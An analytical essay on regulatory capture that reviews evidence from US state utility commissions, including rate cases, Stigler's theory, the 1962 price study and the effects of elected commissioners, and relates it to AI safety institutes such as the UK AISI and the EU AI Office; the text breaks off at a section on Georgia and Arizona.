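# Regulatory capture and AI safety institutes: the evidence from US utility commissions

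## What utility commissions do and what capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulator to make decisions that serve the industry at the public's expense. People often suspect capture, but evidence of it is harder to find, partly because most regulators have no counterpart to compare them with. American utility commissions can be compared because every state has one. They set prices and service rules for electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, and they do much the same job in each state, but the states choose, pay and restrict their commissioners in different ways. Economists began in 1962 by comparing states that regulated electricity prices with states that did not, and since the late 1970s they have also compared states that elect their commissioners with states that appoint them. Their findings may also bear on AI safety institutes, which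 are much newer public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

### Why the state sets the price

Once one company has run wires down a street, a second set would add a great deal of cost and serve no new houses. One company can therefore supply the whole town for less than two could, and economists call such a business a natural monopoly. Its customers cannot switch to a competitor, so without regulation it could charge far more than the service costs. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a guide from the educational non-profit Regulatory Assistance Project, explains that utility regulation substitutes for the competition that limits prices in most of the economy. The regulator sets prices that cover the company's costs plus a reasonable return on the capital invested.

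Commissions deal mainly with shareholder-owned utilities, which deliver about 70% of the electricity sold at retail in the United States, according to *Electric Utility Distribution Costs* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. A city-owned utility answers to the city council, and a cooperative's customers own it. The customers of a shareholder-owned company have no such voice, and *Regulatory Basics* (2023) gives this as the reason for regulating such companies. It is a primer from NASUCA, the association of state consumer advocates, which are public offices that argue for customers before the commission.

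### How a rate case runs

A commission sets prices in a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial. The utility starts the case by applying for higher prices and filing exhibits and testimony from its expert witnesses. Other parties, called intervenors, then ask to join. They include consumer advocates, industrial customers, environmental groups and sometimes other government agencies. Taking part is expensive. Intervenors appear through attorneys and typically bring their own experts, as the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Issue Brief* (2018) describes. An ordinary customer can comment for free, but commenting alone ordinarily gives no right to submit evidence, cross-examine witnesses or appeal.

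Before the hearing, the intervenors send the utility written questions, study the answers and file their testimony. The utility then questions them and files a rebuttal. An administrative law judge presides over the hearing, where lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. The commission's staff of auditors, engineers and financial analysts also takes part, and in Michigan it is a party and makes recommendations like any other. The judge writes a proposed decision. The commissioners can accept, change or reject it, and their final order binds the utility. A party that dislikes the order can ask for a rehearing and then go to court. The parties can also settle at any point.

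The utility bears the burden of proof. If it cannot show that it needs a given sum for tree trimming or pensions, the commission excludes that sum from its prices. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *General Rate Cases* page notes that this happens regularly. Minnesota and Michigan both give their commissions ten months to decide, though Minnesota's can take longer. Between 2013 and 2017, Michigan utilities asked for rate increases totaling $1.53 billion and received $857 million, or 56%.

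### What one percentage point is worth

Most of the argument in a rate case concerns the terms of one sum, the revenue that the utility may collect in a year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Operating costs are wages, repairs and the like. Depreciation pays investors back, year by year, for equipment as it wears out. The capital invested, or "rate base", is the value of the plant in service, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. The allowed rate of return is an average of what the utility pays its lenders and what it may earn for its shareholders, weighted by how much money each group has put in:

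Rate of return = (cost of debt × share of debt) + (allowed return on equity × share of equity)

The utility's loan agreements show what it pays its lenders, but there is no comparable record for the allowed return on equity, the yearly profit rate on shareholders' money. The commission has to judge what rate will keep investors willing to finance the system, and the parties can disagree widely. In a recent California case, the four largest utilities asked for between 11% and 11.75%, according to E&E News' *California regulators propose softening cuts to utilities' return on equity*. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Proposed Decision* for 2026 recommended between 9.78% and 10.03%. The national average for electric utilities was 9.84% in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026).

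An invented utility shows what is at stake. It has 2 million customers and $10 billion invested, half of it from lenders at 5% and half from shareholders. If the commission allows a 10% return on equity, the overall rate of return is 7.5%, and customers pay $750 million a year for capital. At 11% the overall rate is 8% and the payment is $800 million. Leaving tax aside, the extra point is worth $50 million a year to the shareholders, and it costs each customer $25. (In practice customers would pay somewhat more than $25, because the taxes term in the formula includes income tax on the added profit.)

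The utility could spend several million dollars on lawyers, experts and political donations to win that point and still gain far more than it spent. No household would hire a lawyer over $25 a year. This imbalance is the basic reason to worry about capture in rate cases, though it shows only that the utility has a motive.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 article made the idea famous, held that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Later writers have tried to pin the term down. The strictest widely used version comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent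 and action, has consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward its own. On their account, anyone who alleges capture has to show:

- a public interest, described clearly enough that someone else could prove the description wrong;
- a departure from it, in the direction the industry wants;
- industry influence as the cause, meaning that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly produced an appreciable part of the shift.

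In the invented rate case, the public interest might be the lowest return on equity that still attracts enough capital for safe and reliable service. A critic would need a defensible estimate of that return, say 10%, and would then have to show that the commission kept allowing 11% because of something the utility had done, not because of a forecasting error. Even the estimate would be contentious, because experts disagree about what return investors require. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can read the public interest from statutes. This is of limited help for utilities, because the law typically requires "just and reasonable" prices and leaves the number to the commission.

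*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of capture that doesn't require intent. It requires only a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition is adapted from several earlier ones, including that of the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2006). This looser test seems more workable for comparing institutions, because statistics from dozens of states can sometimes reveal influence but will hardly ever reveal what a utility's executives intended.

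Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and they complain that scholars have too often treated any sign of influence as a reason to abolish regulation.

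Capture can raise prices or keep competitors out, but it can also leave rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended, which saves the industry money. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and it is the form that matters most for safety regulation. Wei and colleagues heard a similar worry when they interviewed experts on AI policy in early 2024, with most of the concern being about weak rules or none.

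### How influence reaches a regulator

Bribery is the simplest route to capture and the easiest to prove, because prosecutors can trace the money. Some writers would not count it as capture. In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2014), a longtime adviser and expert witness in utility cases, classes bribes and promises of later jobs as corruption. For Hempling, a captured regulator is one who gives way because of who is speaking, whatever the merits of the argument. The distinction is fair, but it defines capture by a state of mind, which outsiders can rarely observe. Most of the research uses the wider sense.

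A commissioner who hopes to work in the industry later has a reason not to offend it, even without a bargain or a job offer. Carpenter and Moss describe a federal telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for a series of industry-friendly decisions and, a little over a year later, left to become a vice president at a regulated company. They find capture plausible in this case but unproven. The commissioner may have voted from conviction, and the company may have hired someone whose views it liked.

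Relying on industry information can mislead even a regulator who seeks no favors from anyone. The utility knows the condition of its equipment and what repairs should cost. The commission knows only what the utility files, what commission staff can check, and what intervenors learn by asking questions. If nobody enters a competing estimate into evidence, the commission has only the utility's figure to work from.

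A shared outlook is even harder to detect. Regulators and company managers meet constantly, often have similar training, and may come to see a problem the same way without either side noticing. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the older such a body got, the more inclined it would be "to take the business and railroad view of things". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and is not evidence of what the commission later did.

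### Why one decision proves nothing

The commission in the invented case might allow 11% without being captured, because interest rates have risen since the last case or because the company is in such poor shape that investors would not accept less. Averages over many cases are ambiguous in the same way. Wiser and colleagues warn that when commissions approve a larger share of what utilities request, the reason may be either laxer scrutiny or better-founded requests.

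A decision that looks tough is no more informative about capture. Michigan's commission cut 44% from the increases that utilities sought, but a company that expects a cut can ask for more than it needs. Low prices are also ambiguous, since they may reflect cheap fuel or a commission that pleases today's customers by allowing too little investment in the network, which leads to power cuts later. Besley (2002) takes this second possibility seriously in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*.

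Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that lobbying is easy to observe but its influence is hard to prove, because one must estimate what the regulator would have done without it. Bad outcomes do not prove influence either, since laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce them.

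Nobody can rerun a rate case with the lobbying taken out. The nearest substitute is to compare states whose commissions work under different rules, or one state before and after it changes a rule. Four structural features vary enough to allow this:

- How a state chooses its regulators. Voters elect them in some states. In most, the governor or the legislature appoints them.
- Where regulators work afterwards. Some states restrict the jobs that former commissioners may take, which bears directly on career hopes.
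- Who pays for the agency. The money may come from general taxes or from a compulsory charge on the regulated companies.
- Whether opponents of the industry have funding to take part. A paid expert on the other side gives the commission a second source of information.

These comparisons also have a weakness, because states do not adopt their rules at random. A state that elects its commissioners may differ from its neighbors in other ways that affect prices. Studies that follow the same states over many years reduce this problem more than single-year studies do, but they do not eliminate it.

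### The AI bodies

The public bodies that test advanced AI differ from utility commissions, and from one another, in what they can force companies to do. In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot order a company to hand over a model or withhold it from release.

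Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests models for similar dangers and probes their safeguards. It too depends on the developers' cooperation and has no legal power to block a release.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It alone is backed by compulsory powers. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, and fine a company that breaks the rules.

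## Electricity prices with and without state commissions

For much of the twentieth century, economists assumed that utility commissions kept prices well below what an unregulated monopolist would charge, but nobody had measured whether they did. In 1962, Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate* compared electricity prices in states with and without commissions and reported almost no difference. Two data-handling errors made the paper badly wrong about the size of the effect, but its result did much to make economists suspicious of regulation.

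### The 1962 comparison

The comparison used prices from the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no commission regulating electricity. Prices vary between states for many reasons, so George Stigler and his co-author Claire Friedland used regression, a statistical method that estimates how price changes with one factor while holding the others fixed. They allowed for:

- demand, measured by income and by how urban the state was;
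- the cost of supply, measured by the price of fuel and the share of power that came from cheap hydroelectric plants;
- regulation, as a yes-or-no variable.

Stigler and Friedland needed to control for costs because a state with rivers suited to hydropower would have had cheap electricity with or without a commission. Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist, described their study in an essay that Chicago Booth Review (1993) published in edited form. After they allowed for the other factors, prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5%, a gap that chance could easily have produced. The amount of electricity sold differed by a similarly small amount.

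Stigler and Friedland thought that commissions had little to do because customers and capital could move elsewhere easily enough to leave a utility little room to overcharge. They did not conclude that utilities had captured their regulators. That idea entered the argument later, as other economists copied their method. A 1972 survey of those studies by William Jordan found that regulation raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, such as trucking, but seemed to change nothing in industries that were already monopolies, such as electricity. The only explanation that fitted both findings was that regulators served sellers' interests.

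The electricity half of that pattern depended on the finding that state commissions had no effect on prices. If commissions had substantially lowered monopolists' prices, electricity would not have fit the pattern.

### A ten in place of a one

Peltzman reran Stigler and Friedland's main regressions on the original data, which Friedland supplied, and reported two mistakes in 1993. Stigler and Friedland had entered regulated states as 10 in a yes-or-no variable, which normally uses 1 for yes and 0 for no. They had also used common logarithms (base 10) of prices where the calculation called for natural logarithms (base *e*, about 2.718).

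An illustrative coefficient shows how much they mattered. The regression has the form:

log of price = other factors + (coefficient × regulation)

Suppose the coefficient is −0.0125. Regulated states have the value 10 and the logarithms are common, so regulation multiplies prices by 10^(10 × −0.0125) = 0.75, lowering them by a quarter. A reader who assumes that regulated states have the value 1 and that the logarithms are natural will instead calculate *e*^(−0.0125) = 0.988 and conclude that regulation lowers prices by about 1%.

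Peltzman's corrected figures implied that regulation lowered electricity prices by roughly a quarter and raised the amount of electricity sold by more than half.

The correction did not make the result statistically significant. Entering 10 in place of 1 shrinks the estimated effect and its margin of error by the same proportion, so the ratio between them, which determines significance, is unchanged. The corrected estimate is large but imprecise. It is consistent with commissions having no effect on prices, but it does not support the claim that the effect was negligible. Peltzman regarded the particular numbers as superseded by later work. Half a century after Stigler's best-known article, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues still retold the original finding in the introduction of *George Stigler 50 Years Later* without mentioning the correction.

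### Regulation as a good that politicians supply

By the early 1970s, economists had many results that seemed to show regulation helping the firms it regulated, but no good explanation of why a democracy would produce such regulation. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) offered one, treating regulation as a good that politicians supply and interest groups buy.

The state has something to sell to industries because it can compel people, which no company can lawfully do. It can give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer protection from competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it.

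Politicians want votes and resources in return. An industry can supply campaign contributions, fund-raising help and jobs for party workers, and it can pay for campaigns that win over some voters and quiet others.

Consumers could in principle outbid the industry, since together they usually lose more than it gains. Stigler gave two main reasons why they don't. First, people vote rarely and choose between bundles of policies, so learning about any single policy is seldom worth the trouble. In the invented rate case, only the shareholders, with $50 million a year at stake, had reason to study the filings. Second, consumers are hard to organize. Each household would benefit from a campaign for lower prices whether or not it contributed, so most would leave the work to others. A handful of companies can overcome that problem far more easily than two million households can.

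A politician who wants to side with consumers is in a weak position too. If the politician refuses ten industries the policies they want, all ten will back a rival at the next election, but most of the people whom those policies would have harmed slightly won't notice. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake therefore tends to have more political influence than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

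Stigler's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. The better of his two tests examined state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads had less to fear from trucks because they carried freight over longer distances, and where roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Carrigan and Coglianese cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for an explanation of the railroad result that does not depend on railroads' influence. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there. Stigler's other test, on occupational licensing, gave results that he called "not robust".

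In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman describes seeing the strength and limits of Stigler's theory while working for the White House in 1970–71. A committee was preparing to deregulate freight transport when the Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, called its members to a meeting. Ford told them that most representatives had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, and that the plan had to be dropped, which it was. A few years later Ford was president, inflation was high, and a failed railroad was costing Congress billions. Ford made the same reform a top priority, and it became law within five years. Stigler's theory explains Ford's initial opposition well, but Peltzman concedes that neither it nor its successors explain very well when regulation begins or ends.

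### Why the industry gets only part of what it wants

In Stigler's version the highest bidder wins and everyone else pays. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the theory into mathematics and found that even a regulator who cares only about political support will not give one side everything. Support depends on two things, the price that consumers pay and the profit that the company earns:

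Support = M(price, profit)

The regulator loses support when the price rises and gains it when the company's profit rises, but it cannot choose the two separately because profit depends on price. Its support is greatest at the price where another dollar of profit would gain as much support as a price cut that costs the company a dollar.

An invented example shows why a regulator who needs votes sets the price below the monopoly price. A company's electricity costs 4 cents a kilowatt-hour to produce, and at a price of *p* cents it sells 36 − *p* million kilowatt-hours. It earns most by charging 20 cents, when it sells 16 million and makes $2.56 million. Cutting the price to 19 cents pleases every customer and reduces profit by only $10,000, so the regulator will do it. Later cuts reduce profit by more. Going from 12 cents to 11, for example, lowers it by $170,000, from $1.92 million to $1.75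 million. Eventually a further cut would lose the regulator more support from the industry than it would gain from customers, and the regulator stops.

The stopping point depends on each side's political weight, which the mathematics does not specify. Under the amendment, even a commission that leans heavily toward the utility will set prices below the monopoly level, so the corrected 1962 estimate is compatible with substantial industry influence. High profits are also a poor sign of capture. When costs fall, the regulator has more to distribute and can please both sides, so Peltzman expected the most profitable regulated companies to have the lowest prices.

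The model also implies that regulators cushion companies against bad years at their customers' expense. If so, utility shares should move less with the rest of the market once regulation begins. In a rough test, Peltzman found that a standard measure of that movement fell from 0.67 before 1907, when state regulation was just beginning to spread, to 0.60 afterwards. The change was in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Stigler came to accept the broader theory, in which regulators serve several groups at once.

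### Which states adopted commissions first

The 1962 comparison had another weakness, which recoding could not fix. Stigler and Friedland had in effect compared two kinds of regulation, because cities regulated utilities in states without commissions. A company needed a city's permission to run wires along its streets, and cities gave it through franchises, which were fixed-term contracts that often covered prices.

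In 1978, Gregg Jarrell asked which states had switched to commissions first. If the purpose was to protect consumers, one would expect the first commissions to appear where electricity was expensive. Jarrell found the opposite, according to Lyon and Wilson's *Capture or contract* (2012). The early adopters already had lower prices. Electricity was getting cheaper everywhere as the technology improved, but prices fell more slowly in these states after they adopted state regulation than they did elsewhere. Jarrell concluded that utilities under pressure from city governments had obtained a friendlier regulator. Upadhyaya and Mixon took a similar view in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (1995), after re-estimating the 1962 study with data over time. In their model, regulators step in when falling prices cut into producers' profits.

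Jarrell's first finding also casts doubt on the corrected 1962 estimate. If states with cheap electricity set up commissions first, regulated states would have had lower prices in the early 1920s even if the commissions had done nothing. A comparison at a single date cannot distinguish this from an effect of regulation. Stigler and Friedland's controls for income, urbanization, fuel and hydropower remove only the part of the problem that those factors explain.

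### The case for protecting investors

Other economists accept Jarrell's facts but draw a different conclusion. A power station is expensive and can't be moved, so once a company had built one, a city could break the agreement and force prices down to a level that covered fuel and wages but not the cost of the plant. Many states let cities set prices on their own when a franchise expired. There are also many stories of city officials threatening to let in a competitor unless the company paid a bribe. Investors who expected such treatment would have been reluctant to build.

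Technology made the problem worse. By 1917 the cheapest way to generate power was in plants so large that one could supply a third of the people in an average state. Such a plant served many cities, and any of them could try to push its share of the cost onto the rest. On this account, a state commission was a more trustworthy partner than a city because it worked in public, kept better records and had a reputation to protect with every utility in the state. Under this view, any slower fall in prices under commissions was necessary to get power stations built.

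Lyon and Wilson cite two studies that give the account some support. Christopher Knittel found that states adopted commissions earlier where generating capacity was short and few homes had electricity. John Neufeld found that states adopted them earlier where there was already more capacity per person, and so more investment for a city to exploit.

The laws are consistent with either explanation. Wisconsin's 1907 law, which other states used as a model, let the commission control the entry of new companies, according to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Stigler thought industries wanted this favor most. The commission could also convert a utility's franchise into one with no end date, which the city could terminate only by buying the company's assets. An investor worried about the city government would have valued that protection, whether or not the company later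 overcharged.

### Investment under state regulation

Both sides of the dispute expect higher prices under a commission, so prices cannot settle it, but they disagree about investment. Utilities should have built more if commissions reassured honest investors. But if commissions let utilities behave like monopolists, the companies would have needed fewer power stations, because higher prices should have held back sales.

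Lyon and Wilson tested this with federal census data on power stations, collected every five years from 1902 to 1937. They measured how much each state's privately owned generating capacity had grown since the previous census. They compared growth before and after state regulation took effect, which they dated to three years after the law passed. They controlled for the growth of cities and manufacturing, how much capacity the state already had, how heavily utilities used it, and conditions common to all states in a given year.

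Investment fell under state regulation. In states without commissions, capacity grew by about 120% every five years on average. Lyon and Wilson estimate that state regulation cut that growth by 46 percentage points, after allowing for lasting differences between states. The reduction was greatest where cities were growing fastest. One version of their model implies that, without state regulation, capacity in 1937 would have been 75% higher in the average regulated state, 195% higher in California, and only 2% higher in slow-growing New Hampshire. They conclude that the evidence favors capture.

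The conclusion is less secure than it appears from those numbers. The 46-point estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The estimated effect was close to zero when the model did not allow for lasting differences between states. The link with city growth is statistically stronger, and it held up in several versions of the model. But 22 states adopted regulation between 1911 and 1915, so only a few census periods include many regulated and many unregulated states.

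Building may also have slowed for a reason unrelated to capture. A commission that kept rival companies from building duplicate plants would have reduced investment and saved customers money. Lyon and Wilson partly answer this objection with their finding that electricity output also grew more slowly, which ending duplication should not have caused. They acknowledge that this finding is hard to reconcile with earlier work by William Hausman and John Neufeld. It is also hard to reconcile with the corrected 1962 estimate, in which output was far higher in regulated states.

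Even so, the investment study is the best evidence of the group, because it follows the same states over time and tests a prediction on which the two accounts disagree. It counts against the idea that commissions encouraged building, but it is weaker evidence that utilities controlled the commissions. Carpenter, writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, objects to inferring a policy's purpose from who gained by it. A regulator may favor established companies over newcomers because it knows them better and has less reason to doubt them, without being influenced by them.

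Another Jarrell study, from 1979, comes closer to showing how a utility might have gained from a commission. It found that state-regulated utilities carried their assets at unusually high book values, and argued that the utilities had used their influence over commissions to raise those values. A higher book value increases the revenue a utility is allowed to collect, even if the utility builds nothing.

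### One variable for every kind of commission

Carrigan and Coglianese criticize Stigler for hardly distinguishing legislators from the officials who run agencies, although the two work under different incentives and the legislators can change the officials' incentives. The same criticism applies to this whole line of research. State legislatures decided whether to have an electricity commission and what powers to give it, and the commissioners then decided the cases. A utility might have won in the legislature and lost before the commission, or the reverse. Peltzman now thinks that industries often, perhaps mainly, fight the creation of a regulator and then shape what it does.

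Stricter rules for commissioners might have helped prevent capture if utilities got what they wanted in one rate case after another, but they would have come too late if utilities had already got it when the legislature wrote the law. Slower price declines and lower investment could have resulted in either case.

Stigler ended the 1971 article by dismissing the idea of reforming a regulator by preaching to its members. In his view, the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry. Comparisons between states with and without commissions can show whether having a commission affected prices or investment, but they cannot test this claim about design, because the variable for regulation recorded only whether a state had a commission. A state with elected commissioners counted the same as one with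 commissioners appointed by the governor, and a commission with a large staff of engineers counted the same as one with hardly any.

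## States that elect their commissioners

Voters choose the utility commissioners in ten states, according to *Voters In 9 States Will Pick The People Overseeing Their Power Bills*, which the Society of Environmental Journalists reposted. In 2000 Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued that electing commissioners instead of appointing them matters a good deal, because a separate election lets people vote on utility prices without giving up their say on other issues. They also found that households paid less for electricity in states with elected commissioners. Later work mostly supports this finding, but it is hard to be sure that elections caused the lower prices, and keeping prices low can make electricity less reliable.

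### How a governor can ignore most customers

Besley tries to explain why the method of selection should matter, but first raises an objection. Governors need votes too, and nearly every voter pays an electricity bill, so a governor ought to appoint the kind of commissioner the voters would have elected.

The reason is that elections bundle policies together, as Stigler had noticed. A single vote for governor has to cover schools, taxes and crime as well as utility regulation. Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in someone's vote its salience. Utility regulation has low salience for most customers but high salience for the utility's shareholders and employees.

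An invented state with 1,000 voters shows what follows. Of these, 100 are stakeholders, who own shares in the utility or work for it, and all of them will vote for whichever candidate for governor favors higher prices. The other 900 are ordinary customers. They would all like lower prices, but only 4% of them, or 36 people, would change their vote for governor to get them. A candidate gains by siding with the utility if:

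stakeholders × share who vote on prices > customers × share who vote on prices

Here the left side is 100 and the right side is 36. Both candidates can work this out, so both favor the utility, and customers lose on prices even though they outnumber the stakeholders nine to one.

Now suppose the state elects its commissioner separately. The commissioner has no power over schools or taxes, so customers can vote for lower prices and still support their preferred candidate for governor. If everyone votes on prices, the candidate who promises lower ones wins by 900 to 100, even though nobody's opinions have changed. In Besley and Coate's full model, the same reasoning holds when the utility's side offers campaign contributions as well as votes.

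The weak point is the assumption that people choosing a commissioner vote on utility prices. Costello (2020), in *Should the Governor Appoint PRC Commissioners?*, points out that turnout in these elections is usually low and that people tend to vote along party lines. If they do, the party label again bundles utility prices with other issues, and a voter who picks a commissioner by party because of national politics expresses no view on the price of electricity.

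Costello, an economist who had worked for state commissions for more than 28 years, wrote the paper for a New Mexico think tank and recommended that the state stop electing its commissioners. New Mexico's voters agreed that November, so the number of states that elect their commissioners has since fallen from eleven to ten.

### Comparing prices in electing and appointing states

Besley and Coate tested their idea on 40 states that each kept the same method of choosing commissioners from 1960 to 1997. After allowing for each state's costs, population and economy, and for whatever affected all states in a given year, they found that average residential prices were lower where voters elected the commission. Besley later put the difference at about $60 per household per year in 1992 prices, which is around $140 today.

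They also found that utilities in electing states passed less of any change in their costs on to customers. Besley takes both results as signs that elected commissioners favor consumers. The second is more ambiguous, because passing on less of a cost change protects customers when fuel prices rise but also reduces their savings when prices fall.

Most earlier research had found no effect. Costello reviewed the first studies in 1984 and concluded that "it probably makes little difference to the average ratepayer" which method a state uses. Boyes and McDowell (1989), in *The selection of public utility commissioners*, noted the same pattern. They thought it mattered how close a commission was to the people it served, whether or not those people had elected it. In a large sample of utilities from 1981 to 1983, commissions set lower rates where the group of consumers who voted was more narrowly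 defined.

Besley attributes the disagreement partly to the data. The earlier studies compared states within a given year, when a drought or a bad fuel contract could hide a modest effect. Using nearly four decades of prices averages out such events.

However, averaging does not remove lasting differences between states. None of the 40 states ever switched, so the comparison is always between the same two groups, and the $60 includes the effect of any permanent difference that the controls miss. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Commissioner Election Results* (2020) places all of the electing states in the Deep South, the Southwest and the upper Midwest. If a cost index missed some reason why power was cheap in those regions, such as low wages, prices there would have looked low under any kind of commission.

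This problem affects the pass-through result less, because that result depends on how prices in each state changed when costs changed. Low prices every year do not by themselves produce weak pass-through, but a low-price state could still show it if the index overstated how much fuel the state burned.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) is mainly about laws that limit officials' later jobs, but it also records whether each state elected its commissioners. Law and Long kept the states that had switched between electing and appointing them, and gave every state its own baseline price (a "fixed effect") and its own trend over time. Their estimate therefore comes entirely from how prices changed when a state switched, so a state's consistently low prices don't affect it. Residential prices were about 4.6% lower when commissioners were elected, while commercial and industrial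 prices did not differ significantly.

The residential result fits the theory, since households, unlike factories, vote. But Besley counts only six states that switched between 1960 and 1997, so what appears to be a national figure depends on those few states. With so few switches, the usual margins of error tend to be too small. The reasons states switch could also affect prices. If angry customers won the right to elect their commissioners, for example, the same anger might have pushed prices down even if commissioners were still appointed.

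*Do elections prevent regulatory capture?*, a master's thesis from the University of Missouri system, found that elected commissions favored industrial customers as well as households, which doesn't match Law and Long's result. Besley also cites a study that found telephone rates in 1985 were lower in states that elected their commissioners.

Besley and Coate's estimate and Law and Long's have the same sign, and each avoids the other's main weakness, so elections probably lowered household bills somewhat. The size of the reduction is far less certain.

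### What lenders and shareholders thought

A commission's behavior affects investors' returns, so their judgments provide evidence that does not depend on comparing prices. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle used bond ratings, which grade how likely a company is to repay its lenders, to study a selection of shareholder-owned electric utilities from 1979 to 1983. They found that electing the commission lowered ratings. Besley considers this consistent with elected commissioners squeezing utilities' profit margins.

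A lower rating also raises customers' bills, because lenders charge riskier companies more interest and the commission lets the utility pass it on. The hypothetical utility in the earlier rate case had 2 million customers and $5 billion in debt. If a poor rating raised its interest rate by half a percentage point, customers would eventually pay $25 million more a year, or $12.50 each. That would offset part of whatever the elected commission had saved them.

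California switched from an appointed to an elected commissioner when its voters passed Proposition 103, though the commissioner regulated insurance rather than utilities. The market value of life insurers doing business in the state then fell sharply, according to a 1997 study that Besley describes. Investors evidently disliked the measure, but it also changed other insurance rules, so the switch to an elected commissioner may not explain all of the fall.

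The reputation of elected commissions among investors may have improved since then. According to Costello, analysts used to regard them as unpredictable, slow to pass on costs and likely to allow lower returns on equity. But when Regulatory Research Associates rated state commissions in 2016, three of the eight states rated most favorable to investors had elected commissions, compared with one of the eight rated least favorable. Eleven states elected their commissioners at the time, so about two would be expected in each group by chance. These numbers are too small to show that elected commissions had become friendlier to investors than appointed ones, but they suggest that the bond ratings of 1979 to 1983 are a poor guide to the present.

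One possible reason is that utilities adapted. Elected commissioners need campaign money, and Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?* found that commissioners stay in office longest where utilities and fossil-fuel interests supply a large share of that money.

### Low bills and captured commissions

Even if elections do lower bills, elected commissions may not be less captured, because a commission can keep bills steady while allowing shareholders too high a return. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) compared the return on equity allowed in four decades of rate cases for major electricity and gas utilities with several estimates of what investors needed. They found that commissions had allowed between one and five percentage points more than investors needed over the past three decades. They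 estimated that this cost customers an average of about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion.

They also found limited evidence that commissions approve higher returns for utilities when wholesale energy costs are low. If fuel savings offset the higher returns, bills hardly change, so voters who judge a commissioner by their monthly bill would not notice this form of influence or punish it.

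Allowed returns are a better measure of capture than prices, though still an imperfect one. Comparing returns between states that elect commissioners and states that appoint them, after adjusting for each utility's risk, would give better evidence of whether elections protect the public than comparing bills again.

Appointed commissions may also face compensating pressures that no price study measures. Besley cites William Gormley's 1981 observation that consumer groups were much more likely to be active where the commission was appointed. If people organize because they cannot vote for commissioners, some appointed commissions face opposition that an elected one does not, and the price gap would understate the effect of elections alone.

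### More power cuts where voters elect the commission

To check whether low prices came with less reliable service, Besley and Coate counted power interruptions in each state between 1984 and 1997. States with elected commissioners had more interruptions, as one would expect if low prices had held back investment in the network.

Besley calls this evidence only suggestive. Interruptions depend on the weather, and several states that elect their commissioners are in the Deep South, where hurricanes bring down lines. Long rural lines also fail more often than short urban ones. A count of interruptions doesn't show that low investment caused them. The finding is best treated as a reason to check service reliability when looking for the drawbacks of electing commissioners.

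Electing commissioners matters for a safety regulator because voters see their bill every month but see the condition of a substation only when it fails. By then, the commissioner who approved a smaller maintenance budget may have left office. Putting off maintenance can therefore help a commissioner at the next election and hurt a successor later.

Much of a safety regulator's work has benefits that voters can't see. When an inspection prevents an accident, they see only the cost of the inspection. Pressure from voters could therefore make a regulator tougher on prices and more lenient on safety. The safety rules would then be as weak as if the industry had captured the regulator, even if the industry had done nothing. Restrictions on gifts or later employment would not help, because the weakness would come from voters' priorities.

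Voters may demand stricter safety rules than the regulator would have chosen, either after a serious accident or when a danger frightens them in advance. But their attention may come after the damage is done and fade before the next inspection. A regulator whose mandate and budget do not depend on the current level of public concern is more likely to do routine safety work when public attention is low.

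### Georgia and Arizona in 2025 and 2026

For decades few voters gave utility commissions much thought. Rising bills and data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services, have changed that. A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and the utility may have to build power stations and lines to supply it. The commission decides how to divide the cost between the data center and other customers. If the data center pays enough to help cover the cost of the existing network, other customers' bills can fall. If it pays too little or closes early, they are left with the cost.

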